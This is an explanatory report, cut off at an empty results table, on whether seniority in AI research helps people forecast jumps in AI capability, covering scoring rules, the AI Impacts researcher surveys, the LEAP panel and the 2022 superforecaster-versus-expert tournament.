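# Does long experience in AI help or hinder forecasts of jumps in AI capability?

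## The forecasters, the questions and how forecasts are scored

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are predictions of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, such as the score that the best system will reach on a mathematics test by the end of next year. Governments use them to judge how soon they need new rules, and companies and research funders use them to plan spending. Anyone who relies on a forecast must first decide whom to ask. A professor with thirty years in the field, an engineer who joined it three years ago, a generalist with a strong record of predicting elections and wars, and a website that pools thousands of guesses may give different answers.

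This report is about which of these sources has forecast AI best, and above all whether long experience in AI helps or hinders people in foreseeing a sudden advance. Experience could help because a veteran has seen promising methods stall, but it could hinder because a veteran's sense of the normal pace of progress may come from slower years. Argument alone will not settle the question, but comparing forecasts written down in advance with what happened might.

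The choice of adviser matters most for distant forecasts, because people have to act on them before they can check them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of predictions about AI that would match people at most intellectual work, therefore recommends tracking several kinds of forecaster on questions that settle within six to 24 months. Their results would help decide how much weight to give their longer-range forecasts.

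### Knowledge, years and forecasting skill

Established AI researchers have published in the field and usually have long tenure (years worked in it). Newer entrants have worked in AI for about five years or less. Superforecasters are generalists whom organisers picked for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Aggregation platforms, such as Metaculus, Hypermind and Manifold, are sites or markets that combine many people's forecasts into one. Metaculus takes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of $0.60 implies a 60% chance (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*).

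Few studies sort people this way. Most compare "domain experts", chosen for their knowledge of a subject regardless of tenure or forecasting record, with everybody else, and the label can be broad. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has repeated since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 339 experts on the panel, of whom 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry, and 187 were economists and policy specialists. Half of the respondents had more than ten years of experience in their field, but that field could be economics. The lowest experience bracket in the panel's weighting scheme runs from 0 to 10 years, which is too broad to identify newer entrants. Results about "experts" from such a panel are therefore evidence about the effect of subject knowledge, but provide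 little evidence about the effect of tenure.

Skill at forecasting is different from knowledge or tenure. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) point out in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* that organisers can identify experts from their CVs but have to score forecasts to identify skilled forecasters. They gathered correlations between forecasters' accuracy and other things known about them. In tournaments that scored stated probabilities, accuracy on one set of questions correlated with accuracy on another at between 0.30 and 0.75. The correlation with accuracy was 0.10 to 0.20 for tests of political knowledge, and 0.03 and 0.13 for education in two samples. None of these measures counts years in a field. The closest is probably the h-index, which measures how many well-cited papers a researcher has written and tends to rise over a career. Its correlation with accuracy was zero in one study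 and 0.15 in another. These results are a reason to doubt that seniority brings accuracy, but the questions came mostly from politics and other fields outside AI, so they don't establish this for AI researchers.

### How organisers select superforecasters

The label comes from a tournament that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, funded from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed to predict hundreds of events. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* gives the example of whether the Turkish government would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before 1 April 2013. Most questions concerned events more than a month but less than a year away, according to Kokotajlo (2019) in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

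The Good Judgment Project, the winning team, recruited volunteers, ranked them at the end of each season, after about nine months and more than 100 questions, and named the top 2% superforecasters. Its commercial successor still adds people from its public site, where, according to Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?*, top performers can qualify on "accuracy, quality, and other factors". Most superforecasters therefore earned the title through a measured record, but they did not all qualify under the same fixed rule.

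Such a record probably carries over to AI only in part. Skill persisted imperfectly even on the original questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein report correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between forecasters' ranks in successive seasons. They also cite Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, which measured calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. Experts' calibration inside their speciality correlated at 0.39 with their calibration outside it, and calibration on short-range questions correlated at 0.53 with calibration on long-range ones. Forecasters who expect little to change within the year tend to do well on questions such as the one about Ocalan, but they may not do as well on questions about AI.

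### Benchmark questions and capability jumps

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems to compare their progress over time. FrontierMath is a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. In one question, LEAP's organisers asked forecasters for the highest percentage of these problems that any AI model would have solved by 1 January 2026, 2028 and 2031. Forecasters saw the best result as of April 2025, which was 19%. For each date they gave a median, a 25th percentile (which they thought the result had a one-in-four chance of falling below) and a 75th percentile (which it had a one-in-four chance of exceeding). Because the best result to date cannot fall, the organisers raised any forecast below 19% to 19%.

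To resolve a question is to settle it by what happened, under rules fixed in advance. The organisers will normally resolve this one using the score reported by Epoch AI, the benchmark's developer. They also set fallback rules. If Epoch AI changes the problems, they will try to commission a test on the April 2025 version. If scores pass 90% and nobody reports new scores, they will settle the question with at least three outside experts. If a model has trained on the problems, they may adjust or disqualify its result.

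A capability jump is a benchmark result well above what extending the earlier trend would have given. Whether a result counts as a jump therefore depends on how the forecaster extends the trend. Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 5% two years ago, 10% a year ago and 19% today. A straight line through those percentages puts next year's score at about 25%. But benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near zero, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. A forecaster can allow for this by converting each score p into its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), a scale on which the S becomes a straight line. The three scores become −2.94, −2.20 and −1.45, a rise of about 0.75 a year, and another year's rise gives 33%. A result of 33% would be well above the straight-line forecast but would match the log-odds forecast, while a result of 60% would be a jump by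 either method.

A result can also surprise forecasters without being a jump, if they had expected progress to slow. Forecasters whose predictions the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked between 2021 and 2023 underestimated scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recounts that the true scores fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". Forecast errors alone don't show whether MATH scores also departed from their earlier trend.

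### Scoring a probability

The usual measure for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25 (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *ForecastBench*). Some researchers, including Atanasov and Himmelstein, double the figure, so comparing scores across papers requires checking which version each one uses.

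The logarithmic score depends only on p, the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Metaculus bases its scores on the natural logarithm, ln p, so higher is better. If the sign is reversed, giving −ln p, lower is better, as with the Brier score. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance that an AI system will pass 50% on some benchmark by December, and another gives a 25% chance.

| Stated probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if not | Log score if it happens | Log score if not |
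|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 | 1.39 | 0.29 |

If the system passes, the person who said 25% gets the better score under both rules, although that person also thought a pass unlikely. The rules differ sharply for forecasts near certainty. A forecaster who gave 1% to an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.98, not much worse than the 0.81 for saying 10%, but a log score of 4.61, twice the penalty for saying 10%. If the forecast was 0%, the log score is infinite. The logarithmic rule therefore penalises people who dismiss a capability jump as practically impossible far more heavily if the jump happens.

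Both rules are proper, which *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines as meaning that forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a rule that is not proper, in which the score is simply the probability given to the outcome. Under that rule, someone asked whether a fair die will show a six would average 0.72 with the honest answer, 17%, but 0.80 by claiming 5%.

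Squared probabilities are awkward to read, so *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, proposes a "Brier Index", which is one minus the square root of the Brier score, written as a percentage. The two forecasters in the table would get 10% and 25% if the event happened. The Forecasting Research Institute has since acknowledged that this conversion is nonlinear, so the index is not automatically proper just because the Brier score is.

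### Scoring a range

Many benchmark questions ask for a number, and a good answer includes a range. The interval score, which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out for disease forecasts, adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing. Take a range from l to u that should contain the result with probability 1 − α, leaving equal chances of a miss on either side. If the result y lands inside, the score is u − l. If y lands above the range, the score is

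(u − l) + (2/α) × (y − u),

and a miss below costs the same per point. Lower is again better.

A LEAP forecaster's 25th and 75th percentiles form a 50% range, so α is 0.5 and each percentage point by which the result falls outside the range would add 4 to the score. Suppose one person gives 25% to 35% for FrontierMath, another gives 25% to 55%, and the result is 45%. The narrow range scores 10 + 4 × 10 = 50, and the wide one does better with 30. If the result had been 30%, the narrow range would have done better, with 10 against 30. LEAP itself uses a closely related rule that scores each percentile separately. The penalty for a 75th percentile that is too low is three times the penalty for one that is too high by the same amount.

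When a result lands far outside every forecaster's range, the choice of scoring rule can determine which forecast scores better. Bracher and colleagues compared two forecasts of a count that turned out to be 190. One had a mean of 60 and a wide spread, the other a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. The first did better on the logarithmic score because its longer tail gave 190 slightly more probability. The second did better on a score averaged over several ranges because it lay closer to the result. A capability jump produces this situation, so two careful analysts using different rules could rank the same AI forecasters differently.

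### What calibration adds

An average score does not show whether a forecaster tends to err in one direction. Checking calibration helps. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, and about 80% of results fall inside that forecaster's 80% ranges. Ranges can also be too wide. Bracher and colleagues describe two influenza models whose 80% ranges contained 88% and 100% of the results. With AI benchmarks, whether the misses fall above or below the range also matters. If results are often above people's ranges and rarely below, the forecasters have misjudged the pace of progress as well as their own certainty.

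A good forecaster needs more than calibration. Someone who knows that a certain kind of event happens a fifth of the time, and answers 20% every time, is well calibrated but doesn't show which of those events are more likely. Atanasov and Himmelstein therefore pair calibration with discrimination, the tendency to give higher probabilities to events that do happen, and the Brier score rewards both.

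Weather forecasters are unusually well calibrated, and *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* links overconfidence to how often and in what form people get feedback on their predictions. Someone who has done AI research for twenty years has had plenty of feedback on experiments but little on forecasts, unless they have also been writing forecasts down and checking them.

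### Why the comparisons remain uncertain

The most basic difficulty is the small number of resolved questions. Suppose the two forecasters in the table answer 20 similar questions, the first always giving 10% and the second always giving 25%. If three of the 20 events happen, the first has the better average Brier score, 0.130 against 0.138. If one more happens, the second has the better score, 0.163 against 0.170. Real studies are often not much larger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* had 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 from a 2022 contest (XPT) between superforecasters and domain experts. The contest covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI.

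The outcomes of AI questions also tend to be correlated. A single strong new model can raise the best score on five benchmarks in the same week, and a forecaster who expected slow progress then misses all five. Those five results are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Metaculus typically changes the weight of a tournament question if it is highly correlated with others, but a plain average weights every question equally.

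The outcome of a question can also be hard to determine. The fallback rules for FrontierMath exist because developers revise benchmarks and models sometimes train on the test problems. The same model can also score differently depending on how long it may work and which tools it may use, so a change in testing can look like a change in ability. Murphy and colleagues dropped a LEAP question about AI in schools because forecasters had read it in opposite ways. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes an AI system whose questions were verifiable and unambiguous about 96% of the time, a better rate than that of Metaculus, and whose resolutions were about 95% accurate. A 5% error rate hardly matters over a thousand questions, but over 20 it means about one wrong resolution, and the two forecasters above were separated by a single event.

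Finally, people who volunteer for these studies differ from their colleagues who don't. In LEAP, 28% of respondents had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% of respondents worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 18% of those invited. Reweighting the answers to match the invited group left the panel's main results unchanged, but it cannot add the knowledge of people who didn't take part. Several panel members also skip questions on which they have inside information, which removes some of the best-informed forecasts. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey and the median expert spent 44, so a lead for the superforecasters could partly reflect the extra time.

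## Published AI researchers: how their forecasts turned out and whether seniority mattered

AI Impacts, a research group, has collected forecasts from AI researchers since 2016 and has kept most of its questions the same across surveys. Some of the early forecasts can now be checked. It also compared the forecasts of senior and junior respondents, which few other forecasting studies do.

### Who answered, and what they had to forecast

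*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey, which went to 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 352 replied. In 2022 AI Impacts invited half of the people who had recently published at the same conferences, and 738 replied. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), added four publication venues and received 2,778 replies, a 15% response rate. More than 1,000 researchers took part in another round in December 2024.

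Most of these researchers were not veterans. The median career in the 2016 sample was six years. In 2023 the median respondent had spent five years in their main area of AI, so about half would count as newer entrants, apart from those who had moved from another area of AI. The pooled results therefore show how active researchers forecast, but learning much about long-serving ones requires analyzing their answers separately.

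In 2016 the organisers asked when 32 narrow tasks would become feasible, giving each task to a random subset of at least 24 respondents. The tasks included writing a high-school history essay that would earn a high grade and pass plagiarism detectors, folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop worker, and beating the best human players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds. A task counted as "feasible" once one of the best-equipped laboratories could manage it within a year if it chose to. That definition makes the forecasts hard to grade, because a laboratory may never attempt a task that it could do.

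The organisers also asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group answered a similar question about every occupation.

Each respondent supplied three points, for example a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2026 and 90% by 2045. The organisers fitted a smooth curve to these points (a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters). The curve gives the probability Fᵢ(t) that respondent i would assign to the event happening by year t. They then averaged the curves of all n respondents:

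F(t) = (1/n) × [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)]

The published date is the year in which the pooled chance, F(t), reaches 50%, which may differ from the date a typical respondent gave. If three people put the chance of an event by 2040 at 10%, 20% and 90%, the pooled chance is their average, 40%, while the median is 20%.

### How the 2016 forecasts scored

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, graded the forecasts for the 32 narrow tasks about six and a half years after the survey. Levermore used the forecasts for five and a half years ahead because a laboratory might need a year to carry out a feasible task. The researchers' median answers implied that about nine tasks would have become feasible, and Levermore judged that AI systems had publicly achieved ten, with a 90% interval of seven to 15. The researchers' Brier score was 0.19, better than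 the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

Levermore found that the researchers' score would have been worse, between 0.26 and 0.27, if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long or to come 1.5 times sooner. Shuffling their forecasts at random among the tasks gave a still worse score of 0.31. So the researchers seem to have judged the overall pace about right, and to have had some idea of which tasks would come first.

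Their lead over a much cruder method was small, however. Guessing that nine of the 32 tasks would be achieved, and so giving each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. If Levermore had marked one more task as achieved, and the researchers had given that task a 10% chance, their lead would have roughly halved. Levermore's method was a little harsh on them, though, because it treated a forecast of 10% at three years and 50% at ten years as 10%, when the implied chance at five and a half years lies between the two.

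Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) made an earlier check of the 2016 forecasts in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They calculated that the 2016 answers implied AI would achieve about four of the tasks by January 2022, and they counted two that it had. An AI system called Pluribus won at poker in 2019, about two years before the pooled date. DeepMind's Agent57 outperformed professional game testers on a full set of Atari video games in March 2020, a task for which Zhang and colleagues put the 2016 researchers' pooled date at late 2033. They had surveyed a new sample of researchers five or six months before DeepMind announced the result, and that group's date was 2024.

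Levermore knew of no comparable forecasts of the same tasks by another group. The score therefore measures how well domain experts did, but not whether their knowledge helped them or whether tenure mattered.

### Why the 2022 answers cast doubt on that success

The essayist Scott Alexander graded the same list in *Through a Glass Darkly* and at first found the 2016 forecasts astonishingly good. The researchers' dates were too early for six tasks and too late for six others, and only Angry Birds fell outside their 90% range. They predicted that AI would manage the history essay in 2023, the same year Alexander judged that it had.

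Alexander then looked at the 2022 survey, in which AI Impacts asked a new sample of researchers from the same conferences the same questions. They expected AI to win at poker in 2027, but Pluribus had already done so in 2019. They expected AI to be able to group unfamiliar images into classes and write simple sorting programs in Python by 2025. Alexander dates both achievements to 2021.

The respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about a task AI could already do, and so read the questions as asking for something harder. Alexander responds by pointing to five tasks that AI had not yet achieved when the survey closed. The graders judged that ChatGPT achieved them about three months later. The researchers had expected these tasks to take between four and ten years, about as long as other hard tasks.

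Alexander suspects that many respondents picked a number of years that sounded reasonable, such as five for a moderately hard task, without working out a date. If so, their forecast dates would move later as time passed. In the six years between the surveys, the date for the median task moved three years later, halfway between not moving at all and moving the full six years. On this account, the 2016 researchers did well because five to ten years happened to be about right for many of the tasks, and respondents to the later survey gave similar answers when the right answer had become a few months.

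Alexander counted nine tasks in the 2022 survey that arrived earlier than forecast and none that arrived later. This count exaggerates the problem, because none of the survey's 50% dates fell before 2024, so no task could yet have been late when Alexander wrote. A better test is how many tasks arrived before the date by which the researchers gave them a 10% chance. If the forecasts were well calibrated, about three of the 32 tasks would have arrived that early, but Alexander counted eight. These eight errors are not independent, since ChatGPT alone accounted for five of the nine early arrivals, but the errors on the three tasks that AI had already achieved are hard to excuse.

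The grading is also open to dispute. Alexander's table for 2016 marks the transcription of accented speech as achieved, but the table for 2022 marks it as still open. Alexander also lists the Atari task as open, although Zhang and colleagues count it as done in 2020. These disagreements affect the totals but not the result for poker, which Alexander dates to 2019, as do Zhang and colleagues.

### Thirteen years' movement in one year

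The forecasts for machines outperforming people at everything changed little for six years and then moved sharply.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task, 10% chance | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and several rivals released their own chatbots. The date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved 13 years closer. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but that does not seem to explain the change, because researchers from the original two conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

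A large revision is not in itself a mistake, because people should revise their forecasts when they learn something. But the researchers revised theirs after the advance had become public, and they gave no warning of it in their 2022 answers. Their dates for narrow tasks moved much less, by one year on average, with earlier dates for 21 of 32 tasks and later dates for 11. The two kinds of forecast seem largely unrelated. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that the date a person gave for human-level AI was not significantly correlated with the dates that person gave for narrow tasks. Accurate forecasts about narrow tasks are therefore only weak evidence that the same people's forecasts of human-level AI are reliable.

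The largest misses so far are in mathematics. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to need about 43 years to routinely prove, without help, theorems that top journals would publish. The 2023 survey added a question about solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The pooled answer was 27 years, or about 2050. The median in the December 2024 survey was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium problem in September 2026, less than two years after that survey, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

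A median of 2054 allows for some chance of success by 2026, and a proper score would depend on the size of that chance. Even so, the median had moved a few years later since 2023, while the forecasts for every task had moved earlier. Other forecasters also expected slower progress than occurred. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd, who is more bullish than most, had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

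### How the wording of a question moves the date

AI Impacts asked about timing in two ways and randomly assigned each respondent to one. In the "fixed-probabilities" version, people estimated how many years it would take for the event to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the "fixed-years" version, they estimated the probability that it would happen within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with a settled view should give matching answers to both.

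The forecasts varied with how the question was asked. In 2023, respondents who named years expected a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 17 years, while those who gave probabilities expected it within 34. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers. One task in the 2016 survey was to compose a song that reaches the US Top 40. Levermore notes that researchers who had to name a year gave this an even chance within ten years, while those who had to give a probability put it at 27.5%.

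Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019. Their regression coefficient for the fixed-probabilities version was −0.57 on a logarithmic scale, which means a wait about 43% shorter (they read the coefficient directly as 57%). But when Levermore sampled ten of the narrow tasks from 2016, the fixed-years version gave later dates for only five, the same dates for three and earlier dates for two.

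Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the forecasts even more. In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation was 2116, almost 70 years after the date for every task, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues are unsure why. The task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while the occupation question came after others about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Some respondents may also have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, despite an instruction to consider only feasibility.

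The forecast date also depends on how the answers are combined. Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's curves for the Atari task in 2016 and got a 50% date of about 2025. Zhang and colleagues used the same survey but took the median of each of the two curve parameters, and got late 2033. A later reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, rates median aggregation as having a high impact on the numbers, with very low confidence that it is an improvement.

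The wording effect does not explain the 13-year shift, because the organisers used the same mix of wordings in both years. Even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37. But a gap of 10 or 20 years between researchers and another group means little unless both answered the same question in the same form. The effect also suggests that many respondents had no firm view before the survey. Alexander makes this point about specialists in computer vision or robot arms, who may never have had reason to think about human-level AI in those terms.

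### Whether senior researchers gave different dates

If long experience makes people expect slower progress, senior researchers should give later dates than junior ones. Grace and colleagues tested this with the 2016 answers. They split respondents into quarters by years since starting a PhD and pooled each quarter's forecasts. They did the same with citation counts, a rough measure of standing in the field. They also ran a regression to see how strongly seniority, citations, gender, region and question wording each predicted when a respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task.

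Neither seniority nor citations clearly predicted how long a wait researchers expected. The coefficient for seniority was 0.097, with a standard error of 0.131, again on a logarithmic scale. If the standardised unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, a researcher one standard deviation more senior expected a wait about 10% longer. The 95% interval runs from about 15% shorter to 42% longer, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect. Region mattered far more, with researchers who took their first degree in North America expecting a wait nearly three times as long as those who took it in Asia.

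Zhang and colleagues ran similar regressions on 289 researchers who answered in 2019, but measured years since the undergraduate degree, as a stand-in for age, instead of time since starting a PhD. Researchers with more years since the degree forecast slightly shorter waits, the opposite of the 2016 pattern. The effect was again not statistically significant, and neither was the effect of citations. Two small estimates with opposite signs would be expected if seniority made little difference.

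In 2023 Grace and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 1,714 people who answered the question about every task. Neither time in the field nor citations had a significant effect on the forecasts. This is better evidence than the earlier surveys, partly because the sample was several times larger. Time in the field is also a closer measure of experience in AI than time since a degree, because a researcher can start a PhD in physics and move into AI ten years later.

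Seniority did go with a modest difference in views of AI's consequences. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance that machines able to do every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The share was 54% among those with five or more years in their current field and 48% among those with 20 or more. These figures do not bear on forecasts of speed, because a researcher can doubt that such machines would be catastrophic and still expect them soon.

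Two features of the samples could hide an effect of long experience. First, senior people were less likely to reply. In 2016, respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for a sample of those who did not respond. In 2023, authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average author. Second, everyone invited had recently published at a leading venue. Veterans who still publish at such venues have probably kept up with current methods better than those who have stopped, so a comparison among active authors may understate how far some long-serving researchers have fallen behind.

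Zhang and colleagues also recontacted the 352 people who had answered in 2016, and could match 49 of them to their earlier forecasts. In 2016, this group's pooled forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2062. In 2019, that date was 2076. The expected wait had grown from 46 years to 57, while each person had gained about three years of experience.

This change is weak evidence that experience makes people more conservative, because it was not statistically significant and it depended on the wording of the question. A separate test gave a p-value of 0.03 for people who had answered with probabilities and 0.86 for those who had named years. The 49 people had also both gained three years of tenure and seen three years of AI news, and the design cannot separate the two effects. A newly recruited sample in 2019 gave a pooled date of 2060, close to the 2058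 that Zhang and colleagues calculated for the whole 2016 sample by the same method. However, the new sample was asked about an easier milestone for machines to reach, doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker.

All these analyses compare the dates that people gave, so they do not measure accuracy. Suppose that senior and junior researchers each expect AI to master five of ten tasks within five years, but the senior researchers name the right five and the junior researchers the wrong five. Their average dates could be identical, but the senior researchers would have much better Brier scores. Even if senior researchers had given later dates for human-level AI, nobody could yet say whether they were wrong, because the question has not resolved.

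AI Impacts has released the anonymised 2023 answers, with about 250 estimates for each of 39 narrow tasks, and the outcomes of some are now known. An analyst could score each person's forecasts and compare the scores by time in the field. For the earlier surveys, Levermore and Alexander graded only the group's median answers. The surveys suggest that tenure has little effect on how soon researchers expect human-level AI, but they don't yet show whether it makes researchers more accurate.

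### What famous veterans' predictions can show

Arguments about experience often rely on examples of well-known people. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks with decades in the field, advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because he expected AI to outperform them within about five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks public predictions, marks this one as missed. But Hinton had also kept working on neural networks when most of the field had given up on them, and in that he judged AI better than most of his contemporaries did.

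Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran the AI laboratory at MIT, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them in public every January since. He expected self-driving cars to spread slowly, and over the next few years several companies missed their own launch dates. The list is more useful than most pundits' records because he fixed the dates in advance and reviews his failures as well as his successes. But he chose the questions and grades the answers himself. Many of the predictions take the form "no earlier than" a given year, so they can fail only if progress is faster than he predicted.

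Todd recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's advance in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised claims about AI for many years, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but both men had followed computing for decades, so length of experience does not explain the difference.

A few cases like these can support either side. Hinton expected AI to advance in radiology faster than it did, while Marcus underestimated how fast AI would progress, and a writer who cites only one of them has usually already chosen a conclusion. The forecasts also lacked probabilities. If Hinton had meant a 60% chance, one miss would be only slight evidence against him, and judging his calibration with a Brier score would require many more forecasts.

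The choice of which predictions to include can determine how accurate forecasters appear. AI Forecast Ledger aims to record the "loudest" public predictions. By September 2026, only one of the five that had been settled had come true, an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses include predictions for 2025 by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Todd looked at company leaders more broadly and concluded that they had been only slightly too optimistic. By Todd's estimate, a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Bold predictions with tight deadlines attract attention and are also more likely to miss, so a collection of them will make forecasters look less accurate than they usually are.

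Researchers' memories of what they expected are no more reliable. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that 20 years ago even his most sceptical academic colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved a Millennium problem. Now that it has happened, he complains, people say that nobody ever doubted it, including some who doubted it themselves. Without dated forecasts from those colleagues, nobody can check whether the ones who remember expecting it really did.

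## Superforecasters and domain experts on the same questions in 2022

The surveys of AI researchers had no comparison group, so they can't show whether people outside the field would have forecast any worse. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both superforecasters and domain experts to forecast the same events, including scores on AI benchmarks. Participants could revise their answers until 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

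### Who took part

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Its full report lists the experts as 32 AI specialists, 15 people who study long-run risks to humanity in general, 12 specialists in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and nine in climate. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reverses the totals for superforecasters and experts, while a companion post by Williams gives them correctly.

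The organisers recruited experts by writing to research laboratories, university departments and organisations that work on catastrophic risks, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The AI specialists outnumbered the others because the tournament had more questions about AI. In Rodriguez and Harris's podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, called the result a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on forecasting.

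The people willing to take part were probably unusual in both groups. About 42% of the experts had attended an Effective Altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. The superforecasters who did take part may therefore have been more worried about AI than the average superforecaster. Some of the most worried experts may have been too busy to join.

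### How the tournament worked

Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers after discussion. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words in total. The short-run forecasts that the institute reports are the final ones, made after the superforecasters had been able to read the AI specialists' arguments.

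The organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, based on the accuracy of short-run forecasts under a proper scoring rule. They also paid prizes for the comments that teammates voted most useful. A bonus for being right about 2100 would motivate few people, so for the long-run questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had tested this method on about 1,500 members of the public in *Reciprocal Scoring*. People rewarded for predicting superforecasters' answers were as accurate as people rewarded for accuracy, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

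Everyone had to answer the questions about existential risk, but only a random subset of the 45 shorter-run questions. In addition, 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. As a result, few AI specialists answered any one question about AI. Hadshar reports that nine of them gave a date for an advanced AI system, compared with more than 30 superforecasters. Only five gave a probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The number of specialists who answered each benchmark question was probably similar.

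Medians from so few people can be unstable. In the tournament, five AI specialists estimated the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and their median was 25%. In a later survey of participants, 23 AI specialists answered the same question, and their median was 5%. The superforecasters' median hardly changed, from 2.75% to 3%, although the number answering rose from 34 to 78. The organisers did not reward accuracy in the later survey, which may explain part of the difference among the specialists, but a fivefold drop is a reason for caution about every expert figure in the tournament.

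### The AI results

Four of the resolved questions concerned well-known tests of AI systems. MATH contains competition problems for secondary-school students. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics. QuALITY tests reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The fourth question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The probabilities below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong...*. The last column shows the experts' figure divided by the superforecasters'.

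| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
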